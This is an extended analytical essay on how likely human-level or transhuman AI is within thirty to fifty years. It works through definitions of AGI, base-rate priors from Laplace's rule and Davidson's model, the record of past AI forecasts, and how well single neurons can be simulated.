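# How likely is human-level or transhuman artificial intelligence within thirty to fifty years?

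## What the claim says and what would make it true

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds. Forecasts of when these machines will match human intelligence are nearly as old as the field. One of the most familiar is that human-level or transhuman AI is likely within thirty to fifty years.

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as people do it. Transhuman AI, also commonly called superintelligence, means AI clearly better than the best human experts at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early treatise on building benevolent machines, paired the two ideas when it gave the goal of the field as a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind". J. Storrs Hall, in the Lifeboat Foundation's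 *Kinds of Minds*, reserves "transhuman" for enhanced human beings, but this is only a difference over wording. Hall also makes a more substantive objection, that the idea of equivalence is misleading because machines cross the human range at different times for different abilities, and chess programs crossed it early. Most disagreements over what would count as human-level AI come from this unevenness.

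### Thirty to fifty years from when

When someone made this forecast in 2010, it meant 2040 to 2060. The same forecast made in December 2026 means 2056 to 2076, sixteen years later. The 2010 forecast now has only fourteen to thirty-four years left.

In this field, the predicted date tends to get later as time passes. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, observed that the median published forecast had long put human-level AI thirty years ahead, and that the median AI researcher in surveys had said forty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), instead argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, which sets a fixed deadline of about 2033.

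The word "within" sets a latest date but no earliest one, so a machine that arrived in 2031 would satisfy the forecast as well as one that arrived in 2055. The deadline is the end of 2056 on the strict reading and the end of 2076 on the generous one. The forecast is at least as likely to come true by the later deadline as by the earlier one.

### Copying the brain, or building a machine that learns

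Nothing in the forecast depends on how engineers get there, but its supporters have argued for it along two quite different routes.

One route is to copy the brain. A neuron is a brain cell that sends electrical pulses, and a synapse is the junction through which it influences another cell. Bostrom estimates that a human brain has about a hundred billion neurons with about five thousand synapses each, or five hundred trillion synapses. To copy a brain, scientists would have to scan it finely enough to record those cells and junctions, write programs that turn inputs into outputs as the real cells do, and run all of it together on a large computer. If the result behaved like the original brain because it reproduced the brain's inner workings, it would be a brain emulation. This route is attractive because scientists would have to understand the cells and record the wiring, but wouldn't have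 to understand intelligence. A well-known argument for it is that scientists can already simulate a single neuron, so simulating a whole brain is a matter of scale.

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second. Bostrom put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 trillion operations per second. Much of the dispute over copying the brain is about how many times that speed a computer would need.

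The other route is to build machines that learn but need not resemble a brain. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky explains the usual method with the example of sorting photographs. A programmer starts with a neural network, a web of simple numerical units with random connections, and feeds it a million pictures, each labeled "dog" or "cat". After each picture, the training procedure adjusts the connections slightly to make the right answer more likely on similar pictures. Eventually the network can sort dogs from cats, though nobody has written a rule for telling them apart.

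Bostrom's own proposal lay somewhere between the two: a network that would learn as a child does, from a starting layout modelled on the brain's. This would take fast hardware, the right learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input. Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting the connections, would work, because it scaled badly beyond networks of a few thousand neurons. But developers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections, and the leading AI systems of 2026 all come from the learning route.

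According to Hanson, whether it is easier to copy a brain or to build ordinary AI depends mainly on whether brain cells or whole brains are more complex to model. If the cells are simple to model, copying becomes easier because coarser scans and smaller computers will do. Ordinary AI gets harder the more complicated the brain as a whole is.

Either route alone would make the forecast true, so if the neuron argument fails, the forecast loses some support but could still come true through learning. A faithful emulation of a competent adult would have all of that adult's abilities from the day it first ran properly, and few people would dispute that it was human-level. A learning machine gains abilities in whatever order its training allows, and may be far better than people at one thing while very poor at another. The date at which such a machine reaches "human level" therefore depends heavily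 on the standard used.

### Four thresholds

The lowest of the common thresholds is a set of tests. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has for years run a question that defines AGI by four conditions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that this definition is too strict because it includes general robotic abilities, which lag behind the rest of AI, and too loose because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight. A system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

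In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel of forecasters a more demanding definition, based on employment. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten of their colleagues) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise as workers get better with AI tools. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

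An even broader threshold covers every job, including manual work. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both versions excluded work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. The forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The first date falls before the window closes on either reading, and the second falls forty years after the later closing date. The two forecasts should have been close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are about seventy years apart.

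The fourth threshold is transhuman AI. Bostrom's version is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in "practically every field", expressly including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets a slightly lower bar, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The post also uses "AGI" to mean this, so what one forecaster calls AGI may be close to what another calls superintelligence. The scope of "cognitive" is also unclear. A reader commenting on the post asked whether the definition covers visual and spatial thinking, and did not expect AI to equal expert architects or mechanical engineers any time soon.

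A system that proves theorems better than any living mathematician and writes well, but cannot run a building site, would count as human-level under some definitions but not others.

| Threshold | What it demands | The theorem-prover's result |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level tests | Good marks on a fixed set of tests | Passes written tests; fails a set that includes robotics |
| Non-physical work | 90th-percentile performance in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | Depends on why it cannot run the site |
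| Every job | Better and cheaper than people at all work, manual work included | Fails |
| Top experts at everything | Better than the best people in nearly every mental task | Superhuman in mathematics; fails overall if site management is beyond it |

The second row needs explaining because "it cannot run a building site" can describe either a serious gap in intelligence or just the lack of a body. Much of a site manager's day is mental work, such as ordering materials, rearranging the schedule when a delivery fails, and settling quarrels between subcontractors. If the system cannot keep a plan together for eight months or tell when a supplier is bluffing, it fails the non-physical threshold, however good it is at algebra. If it can do all of that but cannot physically walk the site or test a scaffold, it may well pass, because the definition counts only non-physical tasks.

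The four thresholds also need not be reached in a fixed order. A definition that requires human-level performance at every task is met only when AI reaches that level at the last one. An Open Philanthropy report on AI forecasting, last updated in 2016, noted that under such a definition AI might seem to "woosh" past most human-level milestones, because many abilities will be well beyond human level by the time the last one reaches it. For example, machines could be transhuman at nearly all mental work while people still install the wiring in old houses.

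### Possible, built and widely used

In 2010 XiXiDu, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, asked in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims* what evidence supported the Singularity Institute's warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. One reply said it was virtually certain that physics permits superhuman AI, and treated the rest as "just a question of when". Another cited an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that the technology for brain emulation should exist around 2030 to 2050, given enough funding and continued growth in computing power. A third reported that the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at "somewhat more than one-half". All three could be correct, but only Chalmers's estimate includes the event, date and probability that a forecast needs.

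"Possible" can mean more than physically possible. For the individual tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in under a year if it chose to. For human-level performance as a whole, they told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Under that wording, the milestone can be reached before anyone has built the machine. The Forecasting Research Institute's version requires a product that customers can buy. Wide use may take much longer, since employers have to reorganise and regulators have to agree. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on recent forecasts, distinguishes when someone develops a system with given abilities from when it has some effect in the physical world, and from when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

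The forecast is best read as a claim that a working system will have been built by the deadline, whether or not most firms have adopted it. On this reading, wars, bans and lost funding all make it less likely. Many published forecasts leave those out. Grace and colleagues had respondents assume, for the question about tasks, that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and other forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Such conditions make a forecast somewhat earlier or somewhat more confident. Bostrom made a related point that arguments from physics show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and do not show when.

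### Why "likely" needs a number

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. The term means, roughly, AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. Eight days later Mowshowitz disagreed and put the chance under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". The two forecasts contradict each other in words, but their probabilities may be only a few points apart. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, a range that runs from "unlikely" to "likely".

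In its plain sense, "likely" means a chance of more than one half. Forecasters most often report a median, which is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median is 2065 therefore thinks human-level AI is likely within fifty years but not within thirty. The median doesn't show how spread out a forecast is. Two people can share a median of 2065 while one gives a 5% chance to the next decade and the other gives 25%.

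Numbers also settle what the "or" in "human-level or transhuman" does. A transhuman machine could do human-level work too, so the joint claim comes true as soon as its easier half does, and its probability is simply that of human-level AI. Transhuman AI needs an estimate of its own. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, shows how to build one by multiplication. Let *A* be human-level AI within a hundred years, and let *B* and *C* be later developments, each of which can happen only if the one before it has happened. Then

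p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B),

where p(B|A) is the probability of *B* given that *A* has occurred. Nielsen argues for ranges that a reasonable sceptic and a reasonable enthusiast might each defend, and does not insist on single values. To take invented figures, suppose a person gives human-level AI a 70% chance by 2076, and thinks that if it comes, there is a 60% chance of transhuman AI by the same date. The chance of transhuman AI is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. This person should call human-level AI likely and transhuman AI unlikely, and is perfectly consistent in doing so.

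### Which threshold to use

The threshold based on non-physical work is the most useful one for judging the forecast. From here on, "human-level AI" means a system that can do nearly all non-physical work at a professional level. The closest published definition is the Forecasting Research Institute's.

A threshold based on non-physical work fits the claim, which concerns intelligence and not dexterity. A machine that is only good at exams would not meet it. The threshold applies equally to both routes, since an emulated brain without a body would do the same kind of work as a learning machine on a server. It also marks the point where the consequences become large. Scientific research, including AI research, is mostly non-physical work, so a machine over this threshold could help build its successor before robots had mastered physical work such as bricklaying.

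The institute's definition is stricter than "about as well as people do it", because the 90th percentile is well above ordinary human performance. It should therefore be met somewhat later. The cost limit could also exclude a machine that most people would readily accept as human-level. An emulation that thought exactly like a capable engineer but needed a national supercomputer would fail the limit of five times an engineer's wage, then pass some years later once computing had become cheap enough.

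## Choosing a starting probability from the history of AI

The starting probability, or prior, is the chance a careful person would give to human-level AI by 2056 or 2076 if all they knew about the field was that researchers had been trying to build it since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and had not succeeded by December 2026. It matters because two people who read the same evidence correctly will still disagree if one starts at 3% and the other at 40%.

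### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed a problem of the same kind. If all you know about the sun is that it has risen on each of the last *N* days, how confident should you be that it will rise tomorrow? Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed, before counting any sunrises, that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

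With AI, the trials are years of research and all of them have failed. After *n* failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance for the year after that is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When you multiply these fractions together for *m* years, almost everything cancels and (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) is left. The chance of success within *m* years is therefore

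P = m / (n + m + 1).

Seventy years have passed since 1956, so the rule gives a probability of 30/101, or about 30%, for the next thirty years and 50/121, or about 41%, for the next fifty.

These figures are too high because the rule starts out too optimistic. Applied in 1956, with no failures yet on record, it gives a 50% chance of human-level AI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that this early optimism carries over into today's estimates. Davidson also points out that the rule is sensitive to trivial choices, such as the length of a trial. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

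The choice of starting year matters even more. Some people would start counting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. That leaves 26 failures, and Laplace's rule then gives 53% for thirty years and 65% for fifty. A forecast shouldn't go from unlikely to likely because of how we date the start of the field.

### A lower chance for the first year

Davidson's remedy keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% chance for the first year with something more realistic. If the first-year chance is 1/γ, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is 1/(γ + *n*), and the chance of success within *m* years is

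P = m / (γ + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where γ = 2. (Davidson's general formula has one more setting, for how quickly failures should lower the estimate. The version above uses Davidson's usual value.)

Davidson's central choice for the first-year chance of human-level AI is 1 in 300, based on comparisons with other kinds of project. The most relevant comparison is with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. Davidson lists eleven such successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. But this list leaves out projects that failed, so Davidson gives human-level AI only a 25% chance in its first hundred years, which implies a first-year chance of 1 in 300. A famous unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, which suggests a higher figure. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly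 weak and favours a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

Applied to the seventy years since 1956, the formula gives these results:

| First-year chance in 1956 | Chance for the next year now | Success by 2056 | Success by 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 30% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 15% | 23% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 7.5% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 2.7% | 4.5% |

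The first and third rows differ by a factor of about four because the reasons for doubt differ. Under Laplace's rule, nearly all the doubt comes from the seventy failures, which cut the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. Someone who started at 1 in 300 already expected a long project, so the failures only lower the yearly chance to 1 in 370. With that starting chance, counting failures from 2000 also makes little difference, raising the results to only 8.5% and 13%.

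One reader of *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's study, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone give it a probability. Nobody could have built such a machine in 1957, and Davidson accepts that the model is unrealistic about the early years. He tested an alternative in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In that model, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After about fifty years of effort, the two models agree to within a factor of two, provided that both give the same chance of success in the first century. The objection therefore matters little for an estimate made in year seventy, though the 1 in 300 is still a matter of judgement.

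### Counting researchers or computing instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years worked so far, rather than as a calendar year. The two definitions would give the same answers if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the historical rate for American research as a whole. Davidson used the number of published papers to estimate that it actually grew at about 11% a year, so each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as it would at 4.3%.

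This increases the number of past failures as well as future attempts. But when the first-year chance is low, the past failures lower the estimate only slightly, so the extra future attempts raise it overall. Davidson's central figure for AGI by the end of 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. The same method gives about 14% by 2056 and 21% by 2076 if the number of researchers keeps growing at 11% a year, which would mean about 180 times as many researchers in 2076 as in 2026. Davidson expects the growth to level off eventually, so both figures are on the high side.

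In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Computing has been getting cheaper and developers have been spending more on it, so trials come quickly, and Davidson's central figure for 2036 is 15%. The result depends heavily on forecast spending. On one set of assumptions, it is 7% if the largest project by 2036 spends $100 million on computing, and 13% if it spends $100 billion.

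Davidson combined the three versions with equal weights and assigned 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Less generous inputs gave 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, while more generous ones gave 18% and 35%. Davidson also calculated that the 2036 figure would drop to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, as it has not. The same adjustment lowers the 2100 figure to about 17%, so the combined estimates for 2056 and 2076 must lie between 4.6% and about 17%.

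A reasonable starting probability is therefore about 10% by 2056 and 15% by 2076. Both are slightly above the estimates from counting years and below those from counting researchers.

### The record of dated predictions

Many people think the history of AI justifies a much lower figure, because experts have wrongly promised human-level machines before. Their usual example is Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field. In the standard account, given in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". The article suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about the timing, but the timing is most of what a dated forecast claims.

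Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to 1960 and doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser's reading seems too kind to Simon. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so a surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still hire one. Simon could therefore believe, without contradiction, that people would still have jobs even when machines were able to do all of them. He plainly predicted that machines would have that ability, and he was wrong.

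Other early forecasts were later revised or disputed. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". The famous optimists were also not typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years and 32% in twenty to fifty. The largest group, 42%, correctly expected them to take more than fifty years.

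The best-known study of many such forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They took 95 predictions made since 1950 and reduced each to a single date for human-level AI. The dates were often fifty years apart, but 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, and 13 of the 33 others, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than amateurs, and that both tended to put AI about twenty years away. They found no support for the popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

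The predictions do cluster, but Armstrong and Sotala's claim that expertise makes no difference has lost its support. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reported that their comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column they took to mean "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again by profession, 54% of the predictions by AGI specialists fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 36% of all predictions.

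The sample also has problems. AI Impacts cut the 95 entries to 65 in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and statements that weren't about general AI. It also found that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the cleaned list comes from the first AI scientists, one close-knit circle of futurists and a single series of interviews. The list therefore reflects the views of people who like to make predictions more than those of the field as a whole.

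### What the failures show

Until something is invented, every forecast that it would exist by now is wrong. This was true of flying machines in 1900 and is true of human-level AI today. The failed AI forecasts therefore partly reflect the fact that nobody has built human-level AI yet, which the starting probability already takes into account. Lowering the estimate because seventy years have passed without success, and then lowering it again because Simon was wrong, counts much of the same evidence twice.

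Today's forecasts are not necessarily bad just because they resemble failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives a hypothetical example. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one forecaster predicted AI within ten years, another within twenty and a third within thirty. By the end of 2010, three ten-year forecasts have failed, along with two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast. The ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions, because longer forecasts take longer to fail.

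The record of past forecasts shows that confident dates deserve little trust. If forecasters in different decades keep saying "about twenty years", they are probably not responding much to what has changed in between. This is a reason to spread a forecast over more years, both earlier and later. In a talk on the same research, Armstrong compared the Dartmouth scientists, who hoped to get most of the way in a few months, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held nine years later that AI had nearly reached its limits. Both were wrong. Forecasts of narrower achievements have been less lopsided. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a set of forecasts that AI researchers made in 2016 and found six too early and six too late.

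Armstrong and Sotala offer a partial explanation by distinguishing between "grind" and "insight". People can predict fairly well how long a job will take if it needs only money and labour, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. By Laplace's rule, it had about an 8% chance of being settled between 2012 and the end of 2026. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. This doesn't refute the rule, since events with an 8% chance do happen, but anyone who had watched AI improve at mathematics in the meantime had good reason to abandon the 8% estimate.

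### How far to move from the start

Davidson's method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, and Davidson recommends relying on it less the more one trusts evidence about those capabilities. To calculate how far such evidence should move the starting probability, one uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Updating on a piece of evidence means multiplying the odds by the number of times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

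A starting chance of 10% for 2056 means odds of 1 to 9. To raise that chance to 50%, the evidence as a whole must be nine times as probable if human-level AI arrives by 2056 as if it doesn't. For 2076, the ratio is about six. Under Laplace's rule, the ratios for 2056 and 2076 are only about 2.4 and 1.4, while someone who began at 1 in 1,000 needs 36 and 21.

Factors of six or nine are not unusual for good evidence. In 2021 Davidson listed writing a novel, running a company and doing scientific research among the things AI was not close to doing as well as people, and took this as a reason to lower the chances of human-level AI in the next few years. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' own research, which is much more likely if human-level AI is a few decades away than if it is several centuries away.

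The pieces of evidence overlap, however, so multiplying their factors as if they were independent would exaggerate their combined effect. Better test results and optimistic surveys may both reflect the same few years of progress. Davidson's computing-based figure already includes the growth of computing power, so anyone who starts from that figure and adds a separate factor for this growth would count it twice.

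## Testing the claim that one neuron can be simulated

The neuron argument starts from the claim that scientists can already simulate a single neuron. If this is true, copying a brain looks more like a problem of scanning and computing power than one of discovery, and someone who began with a 10% estimate for 2056 might reasonably raise it. Whether the claim is true depends on how much of the cell a simulation has to reproduce.

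### What a neuron does with its inputs

A typical neuron in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, receives pulses from other cells through thousands of synapses. Most of these lie on its dendrites, the branching fibres that lead to the cell body. The inside of a resting cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. When a pulse reaches a synapse, the sending cell releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane, and charged atoms called ions flow through. This flow pushes the voltage up at excitatory synapses and holds it down at inhibitory ones.

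These small changes spread along the dendrites, combine and fade within tens of milliseconds. If the voltage near the start of the axon, the cell's output fibre, climbs past a threshold, the neuron fires. The voltage jumps by about 100 millivolts and falls back within a millisecond or two, and this pulse travels down the axon to other cells. One neuron's pulses all look much alike, so they affect the cells downstream mainly through their number and timing. A neuron model therefore has to predict the times of the pulses from the inputs.

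### From integrate-and-fire to Hodgkin and Huxley

The simplest widely used model, integrate-and-fire, goes back to work by Louis Lapicque in 1907. It ignores the shape of the cell and tracks one number, the voltage V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

Here, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's electrical resistance and V_rest is the resting voltage. The constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. If τ is 20 milliseconds, about 37% of an input's effect remains after 20 milliseconds and 5% after 60, so inputs add up only if they arrive close together. When V reaches a fixed threshold, the program records a pulse and resets the voltage. Simulating a neuron this way takes only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

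Extended versions of this model predict real cells fairly well. *Automated High-Throughput Characterization of Single Neurons by Means of Simplified Spiking Models* (Pozzorini, Mensi and colleagues, 2015) fitted one to several cell types from a small amount of data, and the fitted model predicted both the pulses and the voltage between them. *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types* (Teeter, Iyer and colleagues, 2018) fitted a series of increasingly complex versions to 645 recorded neurons, and the more complex ones predicted responses to new inputs better. In experiments like these, though, researchers inject current straight into the cell body through a fine glass electrode, which largely bypasses the dendrites.

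Integrate-and-fire has its threshold and its pulse written in by hand. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained in 1952 where both come from, using measurements on a giant nerve fibre of the squid. They treated the membrane as an electrical circuit:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, so the left side is the rate at which charge builds up. I is again the incoming current. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a steady leak current through the membrane. Each is a conductance (how easily the ions pass) multiplied by the gap between the present voltage and the voltage at which that current would stop. The stopping voltage is well above the resting voltage for sodium (E_Na) and slightly below it for potassium (E_K).

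The letters m, h and n are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe gates in the channels. A sodium channel conducts only when three m gates and one h gate are all open, so the open fraction is m³h. A potassium channel has four n gates. Each gate opens and closes at rates that depend on the voltage. For n,

dn/dt = α(V)(1 − n) − β(V) n,

where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β the rate at which open gates close. The equations for m and h have the same form.

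These equations produce a pulse without any extra rule. A strong enough input raises the voltage, which opens the fast m gates. Sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further, which opens more gates. About a millisecond later the slower h gates shut off the sodium, the n gates let potassium out, and the voltage falls below its resting level.

The equations require a few hundred to more than a thousand operations per millisecond, and researchers still use them. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026), for example, fitted them to 198 cells from macaque retinas.

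Hodgkin and Huxley published their work four years before the Dartmouth workshop, so scientists could simulate the essentials of a nerve pulse throughout the seventy years in which nobody built human-level AI. We would be about equally likely to have this ability whether human-level AI is thirty years away or three hundred, so it should hardly change the starting probability. Evidence that the simulations have become much more accurate could change it more.

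### Computing in the dendrites

A single Hodgkin–Huxley equation assumes that the voltage is the same throughout the cell, which is false for a neuron with long dendrites. Modellers therefore divide the cell into short pieces, called compartments, and give each its own equation. Each equation includes a term, g(V_neighbour − V), for the current from each neighbouring compartment, so a voltage change in one compartment spreads to the next. Detailed models have dozens to thousands of compartments, though Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough for many purposes.

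The compartments are useful because dendrites do some of the computing. Many excitatory synapses contain NMDA receptors, channels that open fully only when the signalling chemical is present and the voltage nearby is already raised. An input therefore has a larger effect if neighbouring synapses have been active within the last few tens of milliseconds.

*Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of such effects, describes Poirazi and Mel's 2003 finding that predicting a pyramidal neuron's output takes an artificial network with at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex. The review also covers later experiments on dendrites that respond most strongly to inputs at their threshold and more weakly to larger ones. Such a dendrite can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, a task known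 as exclusive-or. An integrate-and-fire neuron can't do this because it adds its inputs, so if either one is enough to make it fire, both together are too.

### A deep network for one neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how large an artificial network must be to copy a neuron with all these features. They fed random patterns of incoming pulses to a detailed compartment model of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. They then trained networks of different sizes to predict the model's output, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs.

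Only a deep network fit the full model well. The successful one had seven layers with 128 channels each, and the version of the paper published in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University brain centre where the work was done, puts the total at about 600 to 900 artificial units for one neuron.

The network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage at the cell body. Its AUC for predicting pulses was 0.991, which means that if you pick at random one millisecond when the cell fired and one when it didn't, the network gives the first a higher chance of a pulse 99.1% of the time. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because pulses are rare. If a cell fires once a second, a network that wrongly predicted a pulse in 0.2% of the 999 silent milliseconds would produce about two false pulses for every real one, although some of these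 would be real pulses predicted slightly too early or too late.

When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units did just as well, with an AUC of 0.991 and 95.0% of the voltage variation explained. An integrate-and-fire neuron needed only one hidden unit. So the full cell model needed a deep network mostly because of one type of receptor acting across a branching cell. For a single branch with nine synapses, four hidden units were enough, even to predict how the response changed with the order in which the synapses were active.

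The target in all these tests was itself a computer model. The result shows that one program can stand in for another and run several orders of magnitude faster, but not that either behaves like a living neuron. The network also lacks whatever the detailed model leaves out. Human neurons may be harder to simulate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared models of both and found that networks of the same size predicted the human ones less accurately.

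### Smaller substitutes

The seven-layer network had about ten million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but much of that size came from its design. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, replaced it with a unit that keeps a set of internal memories, each fading at its own speed, and uses a small network to update them as inputs arrive. This unit reached the same accuracy standard with about 53,000 parameters. When they summed the inputs from neighbouring synapses before passing them to the unit, roughly as a dendritic branch does, about 8,000 were enough. The unit needed between 10 and 20 memories to predict accurately, far more than the one or two variables in traditional simple models.

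These results don't support the popular summary that one neuron is "worth" a thousand artificial ones. Describing the same cell takes ten million numbers in one design and 8,000 in another, so it has no single equivalent in artificial units. Beniaguev and colleagues called their figure an upper bound. It also partly reflects how different the two kinds of machine are, since it would probably take many living neurons to reproduce the exact arithmetic of one artificial unit.

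### Tests against living human cells

The best recent evidence comes from *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They studied 37 inhibitory neurons from human cortex, of three types named after their marker proteins. They had roughly fifty to sixty detailed compartment models of each cell, fitted to recordings from it. They then trained a substitute model for each cell type that ran up to 3,640 times faster than the detailed models.

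Their results allow three comparisons for the number of pulses a cell fires in response to a steady current:

| Cell type | Error of detailed models against recordings | Variation of the living cell between repeated trials | Error of fast substitute against detailed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parvalbumin | 43% | 47% | 19% |
| Somatostatin | 35% | 38% | 12% |
| VIP | 50% | 11% | 18% |

The 43% error for parvalbumin cells is about as large as the difference between one cell's responses to the same current given twice, so no model that gives one fixed answer could do much better. VIP cells are far more consistent, and the detailed models of them are clearly wrong. The models also do worse on timing. In all three cell types, their errors in the rate implied by the gaps between pulses were two to three times the living cells' own variation. These figures are rough because each cell had only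 one or two recordings for comparison.

The fast substitute introduced less error than the detailed models already contained, so the larger source of error is the mismatch between the detailed models and biology. On two parvalbumin cells left out of the substitute's training, its error in the number of pulses rose to 53%, so knowing a neuron's type is evidently not enough to predict its firing in detail.

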